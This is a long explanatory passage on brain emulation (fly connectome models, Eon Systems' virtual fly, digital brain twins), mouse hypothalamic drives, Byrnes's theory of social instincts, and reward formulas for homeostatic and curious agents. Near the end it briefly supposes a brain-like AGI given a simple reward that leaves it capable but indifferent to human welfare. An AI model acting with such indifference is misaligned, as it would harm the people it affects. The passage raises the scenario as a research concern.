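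These large models lack data. Nobody has a complete wiring map of a mouse cortex, so the Fugaku team worked from databases of cell types and of connections between regions. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort that modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, had to invent most of its wiring. Its software placed synapses wherever the branches of two simulated neurons came close enough, then removed many of them until the density matched that of real tissue. A network built this way may have the right statistics, but it is not a copy of any rat's brain and cannot contain anything a rat has learned.

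Researchers have too little data even for the worm. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the worms' neurons would do next. The predictions were good for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each, or about 14 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues used the rate at which errors fell as the training data grew to calculate that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from around 8,400 worms.

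Plasticity is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to simulate learning. A connectome shows the synapses as they were when the animal died, but not the rules by which they would have changed. Zanichelli and colleagues require even a minimal emulation to include synapses that strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear, along with the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. No existing model does well on all their criteria. A model whose synapses never change might predict how a brain reacts over the next few seconds, but it could not learn a new skill.

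The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. The fruit fly forecast is easier to judge because researchers have already mapped the fly's whole brain and built a model from the map.

### Three steps to a virtual fly

The first step was to map the brain's neurons and the connections between them. In 2024, a consortium called FlyWire published such a map, called a connectome, of an adult female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Correcting the software's traces of the neurons took 33 person-years.

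The second was a model of the whole brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published the same year. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, known as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In simplified form, the neuron's voltage v changes every millisecond like this:

new v = 0.95 × v + w × (E − I)

Here E is the number of excitatory synapses that have just received a spike, I is the number of inhibitory ones, and w is the effect of a single synapse. The factor 0.95 is the leak. When v passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to all the neurons it connects to, and v returns to zero. Suppose w is 0.3 and the threshold is 7. Spikes at 20 excitatory synapses raise v to 6, which is below the threshold. If spikes reach ten more a millisecond later, v rises to 8.7 and the neuron fires. If those ten spikes instead arrive ten milliseconds after the first 20, v has leaked down to 3.6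 and rises only to 6.6, so the neuron does not fire.

The connectome gave the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Other researchers had already predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and this determined whether its synapses excite or inhibit. Shiu's group took properties such as the leak from earlier research, which left only w to fit. They set it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons drove one motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. That motor neuron helps extend the fly's proboscis to feed.

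The researchers then tested the model on feeding and on cleaning the antennae. They activated the model's taste or touch neurons, noted which other neurons fired, and compared the results with recordings from real flies and with experiments in which biologists had switched neurons on or off. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. The model also indicated that a little-understood type of taste neuron inhibits feeding, and experiments confirmed this.

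This is the best evidence so far for Sandberg and Bostrom's premise. Apart from the one pathway used to set w, the model contained no information about which neurons matter for feeding, yet its simulations identified many of them from the wiring and one crude rule. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 assessment, which describes the result favourably. But the tests covered two reflex-like behaviours with fairly direct routes from sense organ to muscle. Unlike a real brain, the simulated one has no activity until someone stimulates it. It also treats dopamine as ordinary excitation, although dopamine is central to how flies learn.

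The third step came in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Millions of people saw the posts, and some news outlets accepted the claim without question.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which followed a few days later, is much more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

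1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust on an antenna or sugar on a leg, activates the corresponding sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model.
2. The model calculates how activity spreads through the brain.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. One sets walking speed, two control turning, and others trigger cleaning or feeding.
4. Separate controllers turn these commands into movements of a simulated body with 87 joints, and the movements change what the fly senses next.

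The controllers had learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model doesn't have to coordinate six legs. Eon left out the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, which does much of that work in a real fly. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but Eon used only a handful, and its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The virtual fly also has a model of vision, but Eon calls the model's activity "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

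Eon also writes that its virtual fly largely lacks internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes. A real fly that has just eaten responds to sugar differently from a starving one, and mating or a bad experience can also change its responses. The virtual fly eats by reflex, because the taste of sugar activates a pathway to its mouthparts. It has no drive that corresponds to a real fly's hunger.

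### What the neuroscientists objected to

Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, said that any random network connected to this body in the same way might produce a walking fly. He added that, because Eon had not published the details, nobody could tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one. Shiu partly agreed. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he acknowledged that the system is not a full copy of a fly and said he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

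The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit organisation, was among the video's harshest critics even though it promotes brain emulation. The foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the controllers that make the body walk hide the brain model's errors, because they turn even a noisy or badly timed command into a proper step. The virtual world may also be so simple that there is only one sensible thing to do at any moment. A script with three rules (clean yourself if dusty, eat if you taste sugar, otherwise walk) might look much the same on screen. The glowing neurons in the video came from the model of vision, which was barely influencing the fly.

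Part of the dispute is over how Eon joined the brain to the body. The Transmitter reported that the company used deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a neural network), but Eon's own account mentions only imitation-trained controllers and connections set by hand. If Eon's account is right, Turaga's objection applies to the walking but less to the choice of action. A randomly wired brain would probably not send a signal from the dust-sensing neurons to the few neurons that trigger cleaning. The connectome does, which is a real finding, but Shiu's group had already shown it in 2024 without a body. The virtual fly is useful engineering, but it adds little evidence about how faithful the brain model is.

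### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington connected a simulated fly's body to a simulation of the worm's 302-neuron nervous system and made the body walk. The result, which they called a digital sphinx, showed that a lifelike walk is weak evidence that a brain has been copied.

The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the angles and speeds of its parts. Brunton's team fed these signals at random into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what those neurons do in a worm. Activity then spread through the worm's network according to its connectome. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs. The team trained only this artificial network, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for making the legs move as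 they do in recordings of real flies.

The fly walked realistically, with natural joint angles and well-coordinated legs. Worms have no legs and move by wriggling, and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than a worm's whole body, so the worm's connectome cannot contain instructions for walking. It served a much more general purpose, turning the sensor signals for different leg positions into different patterns of neural activity. As long as these patterns remain distinguishable, the trained network can learn which forces should follow each one. Brunton's team thinks a randomly connected network would have done just as well.

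The experiment shows that when training supplies the link between brain and body, good behaviour is almost no evidence that the brain model is right, since the training can compensate for a completely wrong one. It does not show that the fly connectome is useless or that Shiu's predictions were luck. In The Transmitter, Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, said that anyone who attaches a connectome to a body should repeat the experiment with randomly scrambled wiring and see whether the animal still behaves properly.

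Brunton's team believes that a faithful virtual animal is possible. They would start by working out which muscle each motor neuron controls and which sense organ feeds each sensory neuron. A fly has thousands of these neurons, and researchers have identified only some of them. The simulated muscles, joints and sense organs also have to become more realistic. The team wants modellers to work closely with experimenters, so that models make predictions testable on living flies. Shiu's original brain model met this standard better than the virtual fly that later made it famous.

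Carboncopies Foundation would also look inside the model. A real fly has a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. A good emulation should have the same moving patch. It should also switch between states as a fly does, and if it is meant to copy one particular fly, it should have that fly's memories. Eon's model could not pass the last test even in principle, because the map shows where the synapses are but little about how experience has changed their strength.

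Small errors could matter more in a copy of a human brain than in a copy of a fly's. Mineault and colleagues warn that a brain copy with incorrect physical details may behave in unintended ways, so an emulation of a kind person would not necessarily be safe.

### How much of a living brain can anyone measure?

Researchers can't slice up a living person's brain to model it, so they aim to build a digital twin brain, a model fitted to measurements of that person's brain and updated as new measurements arrive. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang, described in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, argues that a twin's quality depends less on how many neurons a computer can simulate than on how much of the living brain can be measured. The review ranks possible twins on a "measurement-defined emulation scale", according to how fine, complete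 and repeatable their measurements are.

No present method does well on all three. Electron microscopy shows single synapses, but it can't follow a brain that is still changing because it generally needs preserved tissue, as The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* points out. An MRI scanner can image the whole living brain every week, but its images are coarse. In functional scans, the smallest unit is typically a cube two or three millimetres wide. The cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers mapped in 2024 contained about 150 million synapses. At that density, even a two-millimetre cube would contain more than a billion, and the scanner records a single number for all of them.

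Zhang and her co-authors propose combining methods. Electron microscopy would provide exact wiring for a few small samples, statistical maps would give the typical mix of cells and connections in each area, and MRI would fit the model to one person. This is sensible, but it limits how closely the twin can match that person, because the fine wiring, which probably holds a person's memories and skills, would come from other people's brains or from averages.

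The largest set of individual brain models to date is far down this scale. In November 2026 an international team that included researchers from BrainLat, a brain-health institute in Chile, published models of 6,986 people from 16 countries. Each model divides the brain into 90 regions, each with one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. The team scanned the volunteers at rest and adjusted each person's model until its simulated scan resembled the real one. Each region represents an average of nearly 200 million neurons, even without the cerebellum, which contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

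In *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*, The Brighter Side of News reports that personal models of 2,018 people matched their scans 12% better on average than group models did. Only 19 people's models showed no improvement. The team also checked the personal models against the amount of grey matter in each brain region, which was not used to fit the models. In over 90% of the people tested, the models tended to make regions with more grey matter more excitable, with an average correlation of 0.266.

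The models capture something individual, and part of it corresponds to anatomy, but only weakly. A correlation of 0.266 accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The 12% figure measures how well the models fit scans of people lying still, not how much better doctors can diagnose dementia or whether anyone can predict what a person will say or do. The team used the models to relate brain activity to ageing, dementia and living conditions, and they may be useful for that. As simulations of a person, they do much less than the language models that at least produce answers to questions.

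The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that Stanford University scientists will collect data for five years to train a model of the human brain, and that doubts remain about whether the model is feasible or would be useful. The project's stated medical aim is to speed up the detection and treatment of brain disorders, according to Chan (2026) in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*.

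The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned campaigns, each of which will add another mental function to the model. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention to parts of them, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. The researchers record each volunteer's brain activity with an unusually powerful MRI scanner, which shows where it occurs, and with sensitive magnetic detectors, which show how it changes from moment to moment. They make the two recordings one after the other, so the model will have to combine activity from different occasions, even though people rarely attend to a scene in the same way twice.

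Zanichelli and colleagues largely leave such methods out of their assessment because the methods cannot pick out single neurons or spikes, and so lack the detail an emulation needs. If that is right, five years of excellent data will not produce a copy of anyone's brain. The data could still be used to build a model that predicts how a brain will respond to a new scene, which is a different and probably more achievable goal.

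### Does predicting a brain explain it?

Stanford University's *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (2025) describes a model of this kind that researchers have built for part of the mouse brain. A team that included Andreas Tolias of Stanford recorded over 900 minutes of activity from the visual cortex of eight mice while the mice watched clips from action films such as *Mad Max*, which have plenty of the movement that mice respond to. The team trained a neural network on the combined data from all eight mice, and could then adapt it to another mouse with a little extra data. The adapted model predicted how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos and to still images, which were not in its training data. It could also infer some anatomical features of the neurons, although it had learned only from their activity.

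The network's inner parts do not correspond to the mouse's neurons, so the network is not an emulation. Its accuracy still makes it useful. Tolias suggests running many experiments on the model and then testing the most promising ones on real mice. For example, a researcher could show the model a million images, find the one that should excite a certain neuron the most, and show the mouse only that image.

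Several well-funded groups now hope that such models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and others released or started building large models of human or mouse brains in 2026. Neuroscientists disagree about whether these models will help them understand the brain. Brunton and Patrick Mineault, lead author of the survey on neuroscience and AI safety, debated this in *The Journal of Neuroscience* that November, and also whether understanding a brain requires modelling the body it controls.

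The two researchers' earlier work contains a good case for each side. Mineault and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers should first build accurate models of the senses and then take them apart with the methods computer scientists use to study neural networks. This is easier than taking apart a brain, because a researcher can inspect every number in the model, change one and run the same experiment again. The digital sphinx is a warning that a flexible network can produce the right output from the wrong mechanism. A researcher who takes such a network apart will learn how the network works, not how the animal does.

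The mouse model is less likely than the sphinx to have a wholly wrong mechanism, because it predicts thousands of separate neurons instead of one well-rehearsed walk, and it has worked for stimuli unlike those in its training. A harder test would be to silence some neurons in the mouse, switch off their counterparts in the model and see whether the rest still match. A network that has learned only which neurons tend to be active together, not which ones drive the others, would probably fail.

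Such models also cover only the conditions researchers recorded. Volunteers in Stanford's first campaign will watch, listen, remember and describe. A model trained on their recordings might learn a great deal about seeing and speaking, but very little about hunger, fear or loneliness unless researchers later find a way to provoke these inside a scanner.

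## How much is known about human drives?

Most of what researchers know about how the brain produces drives comes from the mouse hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that people also have. Drives such as hunger and loneliness are hard to study in a human brain scanner. Researchers routinely switch neurons on and off in mice to see what happens, but no ethics board would let them do this to a human volunteer.

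The main tool is optogenetics. Researchers use a virus to carry the gene for a light-sensitive protein into one type of neuron, then run an optical fibre into the brain. Light then makes those neurons fire, but not their neighbours. A different protein lets researchers silence the neurons. If a behaviour starts when researchers activate the neurons and fades when they silence them, those neurons help to cause it.

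### Hunger and aggression

Hunger is the best-understood drive. When a mouse goes without food, its AgRP neurons, named after a protein they make, become much more active. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reports that activating 800 of these neurons with light was enough to make mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice needed no practice, and they ate rather than drank. Stimulating a second group of neurons, mixed in with the first, reduced eating and body weight.

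According to *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, hormones signal the level of the body's energy stores to the AgRP neurons, and animals stop eating if researchers inhibit these neurons. Biologists can therefore trace hunger from the blood to a cell type to a behaviour, but they don't fully understand it. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* notes that adult mice starve to death if they lose their AgRP neurons, but destroying the same neurons in newborns hardly affects feeding. The neurons' activity also drops within seconds when a hungry mouse finds food, before it has digested anything. Some researchers think the neurons' earlier activity has a lasting effect that makes food more rewarding. Others have evidence that the activity is unpleasant and that mice eat to end it. A programmer copying mouse hunger would have to choose whether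 to simulate a reward for eating, relief from discomfort, or both.

Aggression seems to work more like a switch. Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011), in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, used light to stimulate a small part of the hypothalamus in male mice. The light had little effect on a mouse that was alone, but if another animal was present, the mouse attacked it. Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males, but 11 of the 16 mice did so within four or five seconds of the light coming on. Two of eight attacked an inflated glove that was lying still, and six of eight attacked it when it moved. The team also used a drug to silence the same region in 33 mice. These mice fought less, a quarter of them did not attack at all, and their aggression returned within eight days.

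The drive to attack also competes with the drive to mate. Before a male mounted a female, the light made him attack her in over 80% of trials. It often had no effect during intercourse, but triggered attacks again after ejaculation. A list of separate drives would therefore be an incomplete specification, because someone would also have to work out how each drive suppresses the others.

### Company and care

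The need for social contact seems to work rather like hunger. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time she spent in contact with her sister afterwards, and an hour together was enough to make up for five days apart. Both results are what one would expect of a homeostatic drive.

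The team found one group of neurons that was active during isolation and another that was active during reunion. Activating the isolation neurons made mice seek contact even if they lived in a group. Mice also avoided the chamber where this happened, which suggests that the activity feels bad. Silencing these neurons made isolated mice less eager for company. Activating the reunion neurons also reduced the desire for contact, but silencing them did not increase it, so the brain may have other ways of registering that the mouse has had enough company.

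A mouse's hypothalamus detects company mainly through touch. Sight hardly matters, since blind mice behaved the same way. Hearing and smell are not enough, since mice that spent three days separated from their sisters by a perforated divider were about as eager for contact as mice that had been completely alone. After a day of isolation, mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and after running through the cloth tunnel 30 times they sought less contact with a real mouse. The cloth quietened more than 90% of the isolation neurons being recorded, though there were only 15. A second strain, less sensitive to isolation, showed no preference for cloth.

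Parenting also depends on hormones and experience. Virgin male mice often kill pups. Stimulating neurons that contain the chemical galanin stops them, and destroying these neurons severely impairs parenting in both sexes, according to *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (Logeman, Horvath and colleagues, 2025) examines another group of neurons, which respond to pups only in mothers. Its evidence suggests that prolactin, a hormone plentiful in nursing mothers, makes these neurons sensitive to oxytocin. Activating the neurons made virgin females fetch pups sooner, but silencing them in mothers made no notable difference, so other circuits can apparently do the same job.

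A single experience can also outweigh the direct activation of neurons. *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression* describes neurons that, when activated by light, make virgin females neglect pups. But if a female's first session took place with the light off, she looked after the pups then and in every later session, whether the light was on or off.

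### How much of this is true of people?

A good deal is known about human hunger. Some children are born unable to make leptin, a hormone from fat tissue that restrains AgRP neurons. They are hungry almost all the time, and leptin injections greatly reduce their appetite. For aggression, there is broad evidence from other species. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reports that electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus provokes aggression in cats, rats, chickens and monkeys.

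The human evidence on social drives is much less detailed. In 2020 Livia Tomova and colleagues had 40 people spend ten hours alone and, on another day, ten hours without food. Part of the midbrain responded to pictures of social activities after isolation much as it responded to pictures of food after fasting. This fits the idea that people crave company, but brain scans cannot show whether people have Liu's two groups of neurons. Findings about the chemistry of social behaviour have also proved unreliable. A famous 2005 experiment found that a nasal spray of oxytocin made people more trusting, but a larger replication in 2020 did not.

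Byrnes fully expects people to have small groups of cells for both antisocial and prosocial behaviour, as rodents do. That is a reasonable assumption, because the hypothalamus is evolutionarily old and similar across mammals. But mice don't worry about their reputations, so the experiments on them cannot show how people come to worry about theirs.

### Panksepp and Barrett

The Estonian-born American neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp (1943–2017) thought that evolution had given all mammals the same basic emotions. He described seven systems below the cortex: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Electrically stimulating particular places in the brain produces organised emotional behaviour in many species, and animals will work to turn the current on or off, which suggests that they feel something. Rats whose cortex is removed soon after birth still play-fight. Panksepp also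 found that rats make high-pitched chirps when tickled and come back for more.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, an American psychologist, thinks people construct emotions. In her theory, the body supplies rough feelings, such as pleasant or unpleasant and calm or agitated, and the brain makes sense of them with concepts learned from other people, so a pounding heart can become fear, anger or excitement. Barrett relies mostly on human evidence. In 2012 she and her colleagues pooled brain-imaging studies and found no region that responded consistently and specifically to a single emotion. A 2018 analysis of about 200 studies did not find that each emotion had its own pattern of heart rate, sweating and other bodily responses. And when researchers asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces by feeling, the Himba did not sort them into the categories that many Western psychologists consider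 universal.

Part of the dispute is about what to call an emotion. Barrett accepts that animals inherit circuits for freezing, fleeing and attacking, but she denies that any of these circuits is fear or anger, because a frightened animal may freeze, flee or attack, and an angry person may do none of these. She seems right about this, since using light to make a mouse attack a glove does not show that the mouse is angry.

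Her imaging evidence is weaker against Panksepp's circuits than against his labels. When Lin's team stimulated neurons right next to the attack region, mice froze or fled. In a mouse, a single cube of a functional scan would cover both groups of neurons and blur them together, and human scans may miss similar distinctions. *From Reductionism Toward Integration* points out that the larger structure containing the attack neurons also affects satiety and sexual behaviour. A drive can therefore have its own cells without having its own region. So the mouse experiments support inherited circuits for some basic drives but not for every named emotion, and shame or professional pride could still be largely learned.

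### How could an inherited circuit recognise admiration?

Byrnes's theory combines inherited drives with learned concepts. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inherited reactions and supplies the reward that determines what the learner aims for. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he argues that a learner needs a source of reward. If the reward in MuZero, a game-playing program, were always zero, the program would act at random forever and would never start to pursue a goal such as justice.

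It is well established that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate drives. The strict division is more controversial because it assumes that the cortex learns from scratch. If the division is right, it is unclear how innate drives can respond to learned ideas. Suppose Ana learns that her violin teacher admires her. In her cortex, "my teacher admires me" is a pattern of activity that formed during her lifetime, and her genes cannot have specified where it would be. Yet the news makes her happy, so a circuit that has never represented teachers or violins must somehow respond to that pattern. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this kind of difficulty the symbol grounding problem.

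Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a solution in several steps.

1. The steering subsystem has crude detectors of its own. The brainstem can react to a scuttling shape before the cortex has identified a spider. Other detectors respond to faces, voices or touch, and together they turn on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another person".
2. Small circuits in the learning subsystem learn to predict these reactions from whatever the cortex is representing. Byrnes calls them short-term predictors. Suppose a predictor corrects half its error each time and the reaction to a real spider has strength 1. After one encounter the predictor expects 0.5, and after two it expects 0.75. Its output can itself set off the reaction, so the words "there's a spider behind you" are now enough to make someone jump.
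3. Attention determines what the predictors learn. If a person is daydreaming about a concert when a spider appears, the brainstem first pulls attention to the spider. Otherwise the predictor would learn to fear concerts.
4. One predictor learns from the person's own feelings what pleasure and distress are like. When the signal for another person turns on, the brain briefly disconnects this predictor from the person's own body. For a fraction of a second, it reports how the other person seems to feel.

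The first two steps have solid support. Brainstem circuits detect faces and threats, and the amygdala helps animals learn to fear a harmless sound that comes before a shock. Songbirds provide evidence that the brain can also compute rewards from something it has learned. As Asterisk explains, a young bird memorises an older bird's song, and some of its dopamine neurons respond according to how closely its own notes match the memory. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. None of this shows that a human brain reads other people's feelings the way Byrnes describes. The fourth step is his hypothesis, and he is less sure of it than of the first two.

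### From eye contact to pride

The next part is more speculative still. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem turns another person's apparent feelings into reward. His diagrams amount roughly to this:

reward = F × A × P

P is how pleased the other person seems, from −1 to 1. F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A is arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. If Ana's teacher and neighbour both look miserable (P = −1) and both have an F of 0.5, but A is 0.9 for the teacher and 0.2 for the neighbour, multiplying the three values gives Ana −0.45 from the teacher's misery and −0.10 from the neighbour's. If a rival with an F of −0.5 and an A of 0.9 looks miserable, she gets +0.45. The same circuit would produce compassion for friends and spite towards enemies.

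Byrnes thinks the circuit would also produce the wish for approval, without any additional mechanism. It is most active when someone catches Ana's attention. People often do that by looking at her or speaking to her, and they are usually thinking about her when they do. If her teacher meets her eye and smiles, Ana gets the reward just as the teacher is pleased with her in particular. After many such moments, Ana wants her teacher to be pleased with her, as well as happy in general.

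The predictors then extend this wish to situations in which nobody is looking. Imagining the teacher's approval brings a weaker version of the reward. When Ana thinks about herself, she tends to picture how she would look to someone she admires, and she feels proud if the picture is flattering. Suppose her teacher values honesty and Ana finds a wallet in an empty street. She imagines what her teacher would think and hands it in, even though nobody would know if she kept it. The drive does not specify which norms to follow, so if her teacher had cared about expensive shoes, the same process might have made her proud of her shoes.

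Byrnes points out in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that people can care how they would appear to Jesus or even to a cartoon character. He hasn't settled whether pride can last without some real chance of being found out. The question matters a great deal for a machine much more powerful than the people whose approval it wants.

### What the theory leaves open

Byrnes calls the whole account a sketch, and the specific social circuits "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the neurons that are supposed to distinguish friends from enemies, or the signal for thinking of another person. Byrnes guesses that the signal is in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. Liu's isolation and reunion neurons are in that area, but so are many others. Logeman and colleagues report more than 70 types of neuron in the wider preoptic area. The experiments on touch don't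 show that any of them respond to a thought alone.

Approval might also be a learned reward. A baby's parents smile when they feed and cuddle it, so the baby could come to value smiles, just as it might come to value the sound of a spoon in a bowl. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, but that would be true whether people inherit the wish for approval or learn it. Psychologists once similarly explained a baby's love for its mother as a by-product of feeding. But in the 1950s Harry Harlow showed that infant monkeys clung to a soft cloth "mother" even when a wire one had the milk. No one has done an equally decisive experiment on approval.

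In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Heyes argues against the common view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and proposes an account based on cultural evolution instead. This does not necessarily contradict Byrnes's theory, in which people also learn their norms from others and inherit only a motive for adopting them. But if general learning can supply that motive too, the circuit he proposes is needed to explain less.

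Byrnes's theory also has trouble explaining why some people care much more about being admired than about anyone's welfare, or the reverse. If one circuit produces both wishes, they should be strong or weak together. Byrnes answers that their relative strength depends on when the circuit fires. Someone who barely reacts to a stranger across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would learn to want admiration more than to feel compassion. This is possible, but the theory could fit almost any personality if its proponents can freely choose when the circuit fires. It does make one testable prediction, that people with low arousal should tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but Byrnes says he hasn't checked it.

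He also used to think that the approval of people we admire matters most. He now thinks it is the approval of people with whom a conversation feels important, because this fits everyday experience better. That is a sensible way to develop a hypothesis, but it is weak evidence for a particular circuit in the hypothalamus.

### Would builders copy the learning first?

A programmer could write a passable version of hunger today by rewarding a program for getting closer to a set energy level. Compassion is much harder, because the program must first recognise that someone else is suffering, and it will learn the concepts it needs for that only after the programmer has finished. A crude detector isn't enough, because a machine rewarded for soft touch might get its reward from cloth, as Liu's mice did, and one rewarded for smiles might get it from photographs.

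Byrnes therefore worries most that engineers will work out how the cortex learns, build a powerful machine on that principle, and only then ask what reward function would make it care about people. If nobody has an answer, they may give it a simpler reward and end up with a machine that is capable but indifferent to human welfare. Engineers could plausibly understand learning before they understand human drives. If the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, they may need to discover only one method, whereas the steering subsystem has hundreds of small groups of neurons with different jobs. Companies also have a commercial reason to fund better learning, and less reason to fund research on compassion.

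There are good reasons to doubt the forecast. Neuroscientists don't know the cortex's learning rule either, and it may prove the harder of the two problems. Knowledge of social circuits in mice is also growing quickly. Fifteen years ago researchers had just learned to trigger feeding and attack with light, and they can now do much the same with the need for company. Byrnes himself thinks a complete wiring map of a mouse brain is years rather than decades away, and that with enough money a human one could arrive before brain-like AGI. Such a map would reveal little about a person's memories but could reveal more about drives, because genes specify much of the wiring behind them.

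Engineers may not need to copy the cortex. Asterisk points out that if large language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Language models learn about teachers, admiration and shame from text, so a developer can refer to these concepts in plain words instead of waiting for neuroscientists to find a circuit that recognises them. Byrnes replies that this works because language models mostly imitate people, and that it would not work for a machine that learned mainly from reward, as he thinks a brain-like AGI would.

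## How are drives built into artificial agents, and how do they misfire?

A machine that learned mainly from reward would need someone to write its drives as formulas. For decades, researchers have written such formulas for hunger, curiosity and the wish to keep one's options open, mostly for agents in small simulated worlds. These agents can look surprisingly lifelike, but they go wrong in a few recognisable ways.

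### A hunger that stops

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put hunger, thirst and similar needs into one formula. They describe the body as a list of quantities, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set level. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set levels:

D = (Σ |set level − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

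The sum covers all the needs, and n and m are constants. The reward for an action is the amount by which D falls.

With only one need, and with n = 4 and m = 2, D is the square of the deficit. An agent that is four units short of food has a D of 16. A meal of three units leaves it one unit short, so D falls to 1 and the reward is 15. If the agent is six units short, the same meal lowers D from 36 to 9 and earns 27, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier agent. But if an agent that is four units short eats eight units, it ends up four units over, so D is still 16 and the agent earns nothing. A ninth unit would lower the meal's reward to −9.

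When an agent has several needs, the most urgent one dominates. Suppose the agent is four units short of food and six short of water, which makes D about 39.4. Three units of food now earn a reward of only 3.4, whereas three units of water earn 21.0, so the agent drinks first. Keramati and Gutkin point out that needs compete in a similar way in animals; hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour.

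The formula works only if the agent values early rewards more than late ones. Two agents might both start four units short. One eats its fill at once and earns 16. The other first lets its deficit grow to ten, which loses it 84, and then eats its fill, which earns it 100. Both totals are 16, although the second agent came closer to starving. If a delay of one step reduces a reward by 10%, the first agent still gets 16 but the second gets only −84 + 0.9 × 100 = 6. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with such discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set levels over time.

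Their simulated agents behaved sensibly. One started 30 units from its set level without knowing which actions would help, and in a million steps it was never more than 40 units away. Another learned to warm itself when it received a signal that came before a chilling drug, as real animals do. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses neural networks to apply the same approach to eating over longer periods.

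### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity has no set level. The most common formula rewards an agent for being surprised:

reward = −ln p(next observation | present observation, action)

Here p is the probability that the agent's predictive model gave to what happened next. Binz's team scored Centaur with the same quantity, −log p, but trained it to make that quantity small, whereas a curious agent looks for situations in which it is large. As the agent's model learns, familiar places stop being rewarding and the agent moves on.

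In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested agents of this kind in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The agents were not rewarded for points and received no signal that a game had ended. In 75% of the Atari games, one version still scored higher than a player pressing buttons at random. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Two curious agents playing Pong kept up such long rallies that the software running the game malfunctioned.

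The agents also learned to avoid dying, although nobody had given them a drive to survive. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict, so it earned them little curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity worked so well because game designers keep showing players something new. Curiosity helped much less in games where points have little to do with exploring, and in those games a curious agent could do worse than one acting at random.

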